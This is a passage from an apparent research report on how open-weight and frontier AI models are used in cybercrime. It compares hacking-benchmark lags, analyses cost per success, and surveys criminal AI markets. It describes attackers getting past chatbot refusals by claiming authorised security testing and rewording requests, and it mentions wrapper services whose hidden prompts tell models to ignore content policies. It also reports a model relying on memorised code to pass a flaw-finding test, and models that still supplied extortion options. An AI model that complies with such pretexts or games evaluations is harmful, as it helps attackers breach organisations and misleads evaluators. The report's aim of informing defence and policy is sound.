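The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because its training data contained few answers to advanced hacking requests. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic's filters block such requests. If the accusation is true, restrictions on a frontier service also held back an open model. The institutes call their own assessment preliminary.

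GLM-5.3, which came out a few weeks after Kimi K3, is much better at building attacks. Kumari reports that it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench. That is close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic announced in April and shared only with selected defenders. In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the US frontier across its hacking tests. Barry used Epoch AI's hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and put the gap at six to seven months.

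GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, although the scenarios were not identical.

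Even GLM-5.3's successes at finding flaws may overstate its ability. In another of Irregular's tests, the model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model can't use that shortcut on a company's private software. Irregular found that closed models also used memorised code, so the comparison between open and closed models may still be fair.

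Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can do. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that this length doubled every 5.7 months from 2024 and that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. Open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

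Using more tokens can make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens per task, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and an open one may not gain as much from extra tokens.

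The table sets out the published estimates of the lag.

| Estimate from | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Ability across all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
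| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four in hacking, while Epoch AI's two figures show a longer lag in hacking than overall. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than four to seven months.

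### Contests with a defender

A lag of that size is a bigger disadvantage when somebody is working against the attacker. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with strong security controls and no planted route in. It expected that no model released in 2026 would break in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done so.

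GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, typically for $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same company only a few months older, failed every time. In July it had produced the best result of any model on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

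AISI tested no open model on Zero Energy. The best open models are probably weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would probably have failed too. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Haigh cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

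When attackers compete with defenders, the defenders can also use the months before open models catch up. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the time an open model can find the same vulnerabilities, the software's makers may have fixed many of them.

But a fix only protects the organisations that install it. An Anthropic researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and $20.40. A small open model may be good enough to attack someone who hasn't updated their browser.

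This is why Haigh's agency tells organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, but many can't. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The faster an organisation updates, the more an attacker is held back by using an older model, and the disadvantage is very small when the target rarely updates.

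Fraud is also partly a contest with defenders. Email filters become harder to fool from month to month, much more so than the people who read scam emails. A fraudster with an old model may therefore write good emails that the filters block.

### When a cheap model can try again

A model that usually fails can still be cheaper per success. If a weak model costs $1 per try and succeeds 20% of the time, it costs an average of $5 per success. A strong model that costs $85 per try and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $142 per success. These success rates are invented, but the prices are close to AISI's for a run on DeepSeek V4-Pro and on Opus, respectively.

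cost per success = price per try ÷ chance of success per try

That gives $5 for the weak model and about $142 for the strong one. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries, where *p* is the chance for each try, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Ten tries with the weak model therefore cost $10 and have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of at least one success. Four tries cost $4 and have a 59% chance, almost the same as one try with the strong model.

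Running a weaker model until it succeeds saves money only if each run is very cheap. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run, a 20% success rate would mean paying $230 per success, and the strong model would be cheaper.

The formula also assumes that every try has the same 20% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts across the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. If it had a one-in-eight chance on each flaw, ten tries would usually be enough. But if it succeeded every time on five flaws and never on the other 36, more tries would not help. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy looks like the second case.

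A failed attempt may also alert the target. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has probability *d* of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out permanently. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, the chance of eventual success is *p* ÷ (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

| Risk that a failure ends the attack | Weak model (20% per try) | Strong model (60% per try) |
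|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 94% |
| 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Certain | 20% | 60% |

If there is no risk of detection, the weak model eventually succeeds, and at lower cost than the strong one. If any failure ends the attack, the weak model is only a third as likely to succeed as the strong one, however cheap it is. Attackers can avoid some of the risk by practising on their own copy of the target's software, where nobody sees them fail. A gang that will accept any victim can also move on to the next one, but a spy targeting one particular ministry can't.

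Repeated tries also get expensive when each one uses up something besides tokens, such as laboratory materials or a purchased account. If each try in the same example also uses $41 of materials, the weak model costs $42 per try and the strong one $126. At success rates of 0.2 and 0.6, both cost $210 per success. If each try uses more than $41 of materials, the strong model is cheaper.

An attacker may also be unable to tell which tries failed. Ten tries with the weak model produce two successes on average, but if all ten look alike and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of picking a success is still 20%, the same as with a single try.

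Checking a model's output takes time, which is a resource like any other. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from the research paper on CyberGym, a test of AI models on software vulnerabilities. The models produced 759 program crashes that might have revealed new flaws. People checked them by hand and confirmed nine. Crashes are easy to notice, so the models' failures would have been even harder to sort out if they had written plausible advice instead.

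### Why skill changes how weak a model can be

An expert can check a model's work faster than a novice can, and can also fix it. If the 20% and 60% success rates in the example are for a 32-step attack, the formula for long chains gives per-step success rates of about 95.1% for the weak model and 98.4% for the strong one. If an expert watches and corrects four out of every five mistakes, the weak model's chance of finishing rises from 20% to 73%, and the strong model's from 60% to 90%.

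Switching to the weak model cuts the chance of success by two-thirds for a novice who can't repair any mistakes, and by about a fifth for an expert who repairs four in five. The four-in-five figure is invented, but any expert who repairs a good share of mistakes will lose less from the switch than the novice does.

The published tests are consistent with this but don't prove it. The Anthropic researcher who spent 20 minutes with GLM-5.3-Flash is a professional who knew which two flaws to give it, and a novice wouldn't have known. An experienced person could often have corrected the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests. AISI says that a human steering the models could have improved their results on Zero Energy, but it didn't measure by how much. A direct test would give experts and novices the same hard task and compare how each group does with a weak model and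 a strong one.

Novices can still use weak models for tasks with a fixed standard of quality, because the models rarely make mistakes that need fixing. Someone who speaks no French can't check a French email, but doesn't need to if the model almost always gets it right. Novices most need a strong model for hard tasks, where it has to supply the knowledge, make the plan and judge whether the plan is working. GPT-6.2 Astra did all of this on Zero Energy, where it received only a goal.

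People who can wait have less need to settle for a weaker model. If Haigh is right, an attacker who can't get Astra's help in December 2026 could get comparable help from an open model within about a year. That is too late for an opportunist who wants money this week, or for an attacker whose target will have fixed its flaws by then.

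## What do low-skill opportunists do when a frontier service refuses them?

In most cases that investigators have documented, low-skill opportunists who were refused kept using the same model by rewording the request or working through someone else's account. Losing the service entirely should hurt them more than it would an expert, because they can seldom fix a weak model's mistakes.

### The attacker who asked for help with his CV

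OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, gives the fullest record of one such person. It reconstructs more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that can run commands on a computer. The sessions used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old by then. The record exists because the hacker carelessly left his working folder on a hacked server that he was using to attack other companies. The server's owner discovered this, copied the folder before cleaning the machine, and gave it to a group of security analysts.

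The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies, almost all carried out through Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker gave instructions of a few words, and Claude found the target's exposed services, wrote and tested the attack code, and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name and education. The analysts believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

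Refusals barely slowed him down. Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one, fewer than one per hundred sessions. This count covers only formal violations, so it may leave out times when a model hesitated and he persuaded it to continue. He told the models he was carrying out an authorised security test, and when one objected he made the same claim in milder words. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article for the security site Lawfare and the Risky Business newsletter, writes that this worked for all of his requests, while Help Net Security reports that it worked in most cases.

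Most of the refusals came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a genuine tester has no reason to do. He still got a list of options, including extortion and selling the data. The logs don't show that he made any money, but they wouldn't record a sale he arranged elsewhere. The refusals probably don't explain the lack of recorded income, since he eventually got the advice.

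He hadn't paid for Claude either. He had copied the agent and its history from a software developer's hacked server, and his folder held several other stolen Claude installations. Banning the account would have cut off the developer too, and the thief could have switched to another installation. The thefts also make him a slightly awkward example of an opportunist. He seems to have known little about hacking, but he repeatedly stole other people's agents, which most people who type a bad request into a chatbot have never done.

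Uren argues that the same man could now "easily achieve" as much automation with Qwen 3.6, an open model run on his own computer. OALABS Research makes a similar suggestion about Kimi, but neither tested the claim. The closest evidence is AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 in a long simulated attack. That supports the argument for a very large open model, which most people would have to use through a hosting provider. It is much less certain that a model small enough for a desktop could fill the gaps left by such vague instructions. The man also had no reason to try an open model, because he already had a strong model for free.

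### What opportunists ask for, and how far they get

Other recovered logs show similar people having less success. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses prompt histories that hackers accidentally exposed online. One person wanted a tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic, and claimed to be testing the defences of a home network. Talos judged that this person understood little of the code. The model wrote a working tool, then began to object as the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then the user already had the tool, but had to argue with the model again each time a new fault appeared.

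Others hoped to collect the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. They asked for critical flaws of every kind at once and told the model to be creative and use as few tokens as possible. The models often asked for proof of permission, but sometimes complied when the user just repeated that this was a reward programme. Talos expects most such reports to be worthless, since the person submitting them can't answer a follow-up question without the model.

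Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that novices in Talos' logs built tools but struggled to get further. A low success rate can still be enough for attackers who don't need a particular victim. One French-speaking hacker used an AI tool to automate attacks on a publicly known flaw, targeted 9,180 machines and collected data from 54 (0.6%). Talos rates this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more experienced attacker, so true beginners would probably do worse.

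*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary criminal chatter. It drew on 97,895 threads posted on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and the researchers read more than 3,000 of them closely. Forum users mostly wanted text and images for fraud, harassment and small money-making schemes. Those who reported useful help with code usually had some programming skill already, and were often describing a day job or a hobby. The study found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with "jailbroken" chatbots, which have been prompted or modified to stop refusing requests.

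When a frontier service refuses beginners, they usually turn to forums, whether or not an open model is available. Forums circulate ready-made scripts and attack kits, often free once they have become less effective, and a beginner who can download one has little use for a model that writes a worse one. New members also join for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

Hughes and colleagues think that safeguards deter beginners. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that ways around the main chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Talos, however, concluded that safeguards offered little protection. The two findings probably describe different tricks. A developer can find and block a prompt that circulates on a forum, but it can't block claims to be doing authorised work without also turning away honest security testers, who say the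 same thing. The people in Talos' logs were also using coding agents, which takes a little more know-how than pasting a prompt into a website.

### Why they stay with the familiar services

In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, which covers 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that ChatGPT was mentioned on criminal forums 550% more than any other model. The next four, according to Cyber Daily, were Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek is the only one of the five best known for its open models, but it also runs a chatbot website, so some of its mentions must be about the website.

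CrowdStrike counted mentions, which don't necessarily indicate use. People name ChatGPT to complain about it, to sell accounts, or because they call any chatbot "ChatGPT". Claude came fifth, yet it did most of the work in the best-documented attack by an inexpert hacker. The count does fit Hughes and colleagues' keyword search, in which ChatGPT led throughout. Their search also shows a sharp rise in talk about Claude in early 2026, after CrowdStrike's period ended.

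CrowdStrike's figure doesn't explain why people prefer ChatGPT. In the blog post *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, the security vendor Transmit Security attributes the preference to ease, since users of hosted products don't have to set up infrastructure. In July 2026, Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take significant technical expertise and computing resources.

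That is true of running a large model yourself, but using a hosted open model takes only an account and a few dollars. Habit or not knowing about the hosts may now explain more of the preference than hardware does.

A frontier service is also easy to get back into. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and frequent requests for help in evading bans. Many of the buyers wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching usage limits, which are unrelated to refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that let a program charge its requests to a customer's account. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Because the activist built a tool for finding the keys, they were probably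 more capable than most opportunists, and Anthropic says that it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical.

People who buy stolen access may also get a different model without knowing it. One group in Anthropic's report sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly sent requests to another AI model, while its software stole customers' account details. A would-be fraudster who bought this access would have judged Claude by the other model's results.

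Another easy step is to use a model with weaker safeguards from the same company. Every hacking case in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have much stricter safeguards against hacking. It is unclear how many of those users had tried the stricter models first. For any who had, picking an older model from a menu would have been much easier than setting up an open one.

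### Signs that some are moving

The release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 prompted the first reports that this could change. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily the model complied with hacking requests, even when given very thin excuses. Roye Bass of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, said that criminals who used to buy illicit chatbots and stolen keys could now build their own versions from GLM-5.2 and run them privately.

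Baker said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen wasn't very good, and that the skill needed to use AI at a much larger scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

Axios' July article says that the barriers of restricted access, high cost and little reason to change tactics were starting to fall. Its main example is JadePuffer, an extortion attack in which one person used AI agents for most of the work. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that investigated it, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, in which case victims could not have paid. As Transmit Security points out, Sysdig couldn't identify the model, so JadePuffer is evidence of more automation but not of a move to open models.

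The recovered logs contain one clear switch after a refusal. A Spanish-speaking hacker in Talos' collection spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. When it kept refusing, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In at least one case the attack reached a database of more than 1,300 users. Talos doesn't describe this person as a novice. They had built a permanent agent with its own memory and standing instructions, and someone who can do that can easily change the model it runs on.

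### People planning violence

Lone attackers have also used ordinary chatbots while planning violence. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about his plan. OpenAI said the answers contained warnings and information already public on the internet. A federal criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice in the bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May cites records of the bomber researching explosions with an AI chat program, which officials did not name. The soldier belonged to the US Army's special forces, so he was not a novice with weapons, and neither attacker is known to have switched to an open model.

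The closest thing to a record of what a banned user did next comes from the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. After the shooting, it disclosed that the attacker had returned to the service by opening a second account, which takes minutes.

These three cases suggest that someone who asks a chatbot questions in private and doesn't belong to any forum may not hear about altered models. Three cases are too few to show what violent people usually do.

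### Three reasons for not switching

Some low-skill opportunists don't know what else is available. Forum members trade tips on open models, but even their knowledge is patchy. In 2024, people claiming to be the developers of a paid underground chatbot complained that the press had exaggerated it, and wrote that it ran on an open model anyone could download for free. Their customers had presumably not realised this. The thousands of already altered models on Hugging Face don't help someone who has never heard of the site, though news coverage of them might.

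Others know about open models but can't get one running. Most of this barrier is gone, because they can download models whose safeguards have already been removed or use them on websites without installing anything. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, examined 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found that users skilled with language models were posting instructions for building private chatbots from such models.

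The third obstacle is disappointing results, which newer open models have only partly overcome. Forum users in the study by Hughes and colleagues described offline open models as slower and much less useful than the big chatbots, and complained that a downloaded model never improves. Those threads end in December 2025, half a year before GLM-5.2, and mostly concern models that people could run at home. A hosted model of GLM-5.2's size resolves the complaint about quality, but it doesn't help users who can't tell which part of the code has broken, a problem forum members mention even with the best closed models.

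No option removes all of these difficulties. The table compares the options for someone with under $1,000 and no technical skill. The ratings are this report's own judgement.

| Option | Can an opportunist set it up? | Quality | Will it refuse? | Who can see the requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, resold or stolen frontier account | Yes, with some risk of a scam | Highest | Sometimes | The developer |
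| Altered small model on a laptop | Yes, with ready-made software | Low | Rarely | Nobody else |
| Large open model through a host | Yes | High | Sometimes, but easy to talk round | The host |
| Altered large model on rented processors | Not without help | High | Rarely | Normally nobody else |

The laptop model is free and writes scam emails well enough that a refused fraudster who hears about it has little reason to return to the frontier service. For a break-in, the opportunist needs a stronger option. The frontier account is the best one they can manage, and rewording the request often works. This would change if a host offered a large altered model, which would be as convenient as the option in the third row and as likely to comply as the one in the fourth.

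### The people nobody counts

All of this evidence comes from people who were active or careless enough to be noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the accounts they caught. Talos and OALABS Research found hackers who had left their files exposed. Talos' logs come from tools that connect to cloud services, so someone who had used a local model from the beginning would hardly appear in them. Forum posts cover only what people are willing to discuss with strangers, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the users who do best with AI may have the least reason to post about it.

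None of these collections includes people who closed the window after a frontier service refused their harmful request. Only the frontier provider knows about the refusal, and it can't tell whether the user gave up, found a script on a forum or opened an account with a host of open models. The host doesn't know that its new customer was refused elsewhere. The one switch in Talos' logs could therefore be a rare event or one of thousands.

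None of these investigations followed a group of refused or banned users to see what they did afterwards. Refusal counts can't show this either. The man with ten violations in a thousand sessions kept going, but a beginner who stopped at the first refusal would have left a log with one violation in one session, which no analyst would have had reason to recover.

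## How do organised criminal groups and skilled lone operators use open models?

Someone who can't run a large altered model can try to rent one from a person who can. Criminals already sell access to AI this way, and organised groups also hire people to set models up for them. Many of the AI products criminals sell are not what the buyer expects, and some don't use an open model at all.

Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity companies, which benefit when the threat looks serious. Two of the fullest accounts are ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* and Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). People who sell criminal AI services also have reasons to exaggerate, and both ReliaQuest and Sophos (*AI in the underground*) warn that they can't fully verify the sellers' claims. The prices in this section are therefore asking prices, which may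 differ from what buyers pay.

### What the sellers offer

The easiest product to make is a wrapper, a website or chat bot that forwards each request to someone else's model, usually with a hidden prompt meant to prevent refusals. The seller of one product, Xanthorox, advertised it as a custom AI running on private servers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had linked to the service. Using a wrapper like Xanthorox doesn't count as substitution, though customers may think they have stopped using the big developers' models, because it gets round a frontier service's restrictions without replacing the service.

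Other sellers do run open models. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, a service that the security company Cato Networks investigated in 2025. Cato traced all of Nytheon's chat models to free downloads from developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. The general text model was a version of Llama 3.2 that a hobbyist had altered for writing fiction. Nytheon's operator added a long system prompt telling the models to ignore content policies, and used commercial services to read scanned documents and transcribe speech.

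Sellers can choose from many altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified more than 11,000 uncensored open models in 2025, including merged and retrained models and models with a refusal mechanism removed.

Sellers in this market also offer access to frontier services through resold subscriptions, stolen accounts and stolen keys. Rapid7 thinks researchers have paid too little attention to this trade. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool sold without a model. The buyer adds stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for the model use. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company that found the advertisement, couldn't check the figure.

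Criminal chatbots that share a brand name can be different products. WormGPT is the best-known name, but the original closed in August 2023. Rapid7 found that later products using the name share none of its code and often forward requests to existing models such as xAI's Grok or the open model Mixtral.

Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one WormGPT service. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that the service ran on Mistral-7B, a small open model. At 4 bits per parameter, that model needs about 3.5 GB of memory, so subscribers could have run it on a laptop for free. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* adds that the service mostly retold public security articles, and that the advertised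 virus generator and automatic scanner didn't exist. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. An analyst told Vedomosti that people who buy cyberattack tools are unlikely to go to the police to get their money back.

Some of the products do work. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used WormGPT 4 to produce a working program for encrypting a victim's files, another for stealing data, and a convincing ransom note, according to TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware*.

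| Product | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT copycat | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, or $220 for life | TechRadar |
| Criminal chatbots generally | $20 to $50 a month, $200 to $350 for premium versions, $1,000 at the top | Vedomosti |
| The open model GLM through an unofficial reseller | $0.053 per million tokens read | Help Net Security |
| Frontier account meant for vetted defenders | $140 at first, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |
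| AI system built to order | $1,500 to over $8,000 | ReliaQuest |

Rapid7 warns that these prices swing widely as services close, change their names or turn out to be scams. It also reports that at the cheap end, most criminals still use free tools and stolen accounts, while the most expensive services claim to run their own models.

The reseller offered GLM for less than a twentieth of the official price of $1.12 per million tokens. Because hosting a large model costs money, a discount that large suggests the reseller was using stolen accounts or selling a smaller model under GLM's name. If the offer is real, criminals can get an open model through a reseller for almost nothing.

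### One supplier, many buyers

Cybercriminals divided up work like this long before AI. Hughes and colleagues describe how early hacking tools were so hard to use that a business developed around helping customers configure them. Suppliers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell access as a service, so customers no longer had to understand how the tools worked.

Some AI suppliers work the same way. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) covers an academic study of 163 forum discussions from the first seven months of 2025. Some sellers offered to host language models for clients who lacked the equipment. Several forum users complained that training a model for attacks took a long time even on expensive consumer graphics cards, which is a good reason to pay a specialist.

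Groups also recruit people with AI skills. ReliaQuest found forum users looking for someone to build software for an AI call centre and for people who could put language models into production. Several of these requests drew multiple offers of help. Sophos has seen more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists since January 2026, including from established recruiters who previously advertised for programmers and social engineers. One long-standing forum member announced Leak Bazaar, a service that supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen company data and sell the valuable parts. A group that can break into a company but can't read a million stolen files could use a service like that without running a model itself.

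Using a rented model takes only Zhang's Basic level of skill. The supplier needs Intermediate skill to run the model, and perhaps more to connect it to other software, but only has to set this up once for all customers.

The supplier can sell tools more easily than knowledge of the crime. A gang that already runs phone fraud has scripts, callers and ways to move the money, so it may lack only AI call-centre software, whereas a beginner who rents that software lacks everything else. In hacking, too, an experienced intruder can correct a rented model's mistakes and a beginner can't. Division of labour therefore probably helps organised groups more than beginners, who make up most of the customers for criminal chatbots, according to Oleg Skulkin of the Russian security company BI.ZONE, who spoke to Vedomosti.

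Hosting costs may explain why so many of these chatbots are poor. Eight H200s, enough to run GLM-5.3, rent for about $22,000 a month. A seller would need 440 subscribers at $50 a month to cover the rent, or 110 at $200. The WormGPT service with the leaked code had about 200 paying users, so at $50 each it would have earned $10,000 a month, less than half the rent. Mistral-7B runs on a single cheap graphics card, so a seller whose customers can't tell the difference has a strong financial incentive to use it.

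Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes another service, an uncensored assistant on the Tor anonymity network that needs no account. The security company Resecurity found that some coding tasks took DIG AI three to five minutes, and concluded that the operators had limited computing power.

Despite these figures, a criminal seller could still host a large altered model. Vedomosti cites a January 2026 count by the security company Group-IB, which found at least three sellers charging $30 to $200 a month, with more than 1,000 customers. A seller with a few hundred customers paying close to $200 a month could rent the machine and make a profit. Beginners would then have a strong model that rarely refuses, with nothing to install.

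People who pay for a criminal AI service to avoid a frontier developer's record-keeping can still have their data leaked. Somebody breached WormGPT in 2026 and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security's report on Bitsight's work. If the authorities shut down a supplier, every customer loses access at once, but a supplier who uses an open model can start again on another server with the same files. Xanthorox's operator, by contrast, had to find new accounts with Google or change models.

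### Why criminals choose open models, and why they still pay for frontier ones

ReliaQuest found that forum users increasingly prefer uncensored open models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral because the models behave predictably, they can run locally, which keeps the work private, and no provider can end the session. Forum users know that these models are weaker than the frontier services, but many accept this because a refusal halfway through a job can be worse for them than a somewhat weaker answer.

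One Russian-speaking user complained to others about ChatGPT's models that "their censorship gets stronger and stronger with each update". Jailbreaks soon stop working, so anyone who builds a fraud operation around one has to keep repairing it. An open model on the user's own machine will behave the same next month as it does now. This consistency may matter more than quality to a group that sends thousands of messages a day through automated software, but it matters much less to a person who wants one good answer.

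Bitsight reviewed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, which Bitsight sees as a sign that skilled criminals are moving to them. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply, and some remove the safeguards themselves. But jailbreaking was still the most popular topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters, so many of the same people evidently still want to use frontier models.

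Flashpoint, which sells intelligence on criminal forums, makes a much stronger claim about the same period in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats*. It says that criminals moved to running customised models on their own equipment in the first half of 2026, and so had less need to discuss or buy AI in public. It gives no example of a criminal who did so, and the claim is hard to test because Flashpoint expects the people who move to stop posting. Hughes and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in the question, found mostly mainstream products in use up to the end of 2025. Open models have probably gained ground since then, but there is little evidence of a wholesale move.

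There is also little sign of criminals training models to be better at crime. BI.ZONE's Skulkin says that a seller's "own model" is usually an open one with further training, which may only have made it more compliant. Google's investigators found that criminals struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones instead. In a Russian-language discussion that ReliaQuest read, a forum member said nobody had built a capable "AI hacker" because of invented answers, limits on how much text a model can handle at once, and costs far beyond most criminals' means. OpenAI gained little from training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, which is consistent with the forum member's view.

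Some people pay for accounts meant for vetted defenders as an alternative to open models. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give approved security teams fuller access for hacking-related work. One forum member argued that such an account, with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, was the only stable choice even though Fable 5 was smarter, because the smartest model "is useless for our purposes if you can't bypass its restrictions". Others asked how to get an account, and one said they had already paid somebody $500.

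For $500, the same person could have bought about 114 million output tokens from GLM-5.3 at Featherless' price, or rented eight H200s for 16 hours. Anyone who pays that much for an account that the developer may close at any time must either expect a considerably better model or not know how cheap open models have become. The buyer in this discussion would accept a model below the very best as long as it complied. People who choose Qwen make the same trade-off with a somewhat less capable model.

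ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts existed. The seller posted the offer in several discussions and raised the price, citing high demand, but a scammer would do the same. Even a genuine account would carry some risk for the buyer, because the developer has checked the identity of whoever opened it and may monitor its use.

Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, scored five ways attackers get access to a model from 0 to 5 on several qualities. Paying for a frontier model through a middleman who accepts cryptocurrency got 5 for capability and 2 for compliance with harmful requests. Using an exposed server that runs somebody else's open model got 3 for capability and 5 for compliance. Fishbein considers exposed servers the most durable route. A criminal operation that researchers call Bizarre Bazaar sells subscriptions to a gateway built on hijacked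 servers.

Fishbein rated stolen keys poorly because few of them lasted. She and a colleague found 647 keys in files submitted to a public malware-scanning service, and about 99.5% no longer worked. But those keys had been in a public archive, often for a long time. A key stolen during a break-in is fresh, and its owner doesn't know it is missing. Anthropic describes one group using such a key for about three weeks.

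### The operator who ran attacks on DeepSeek

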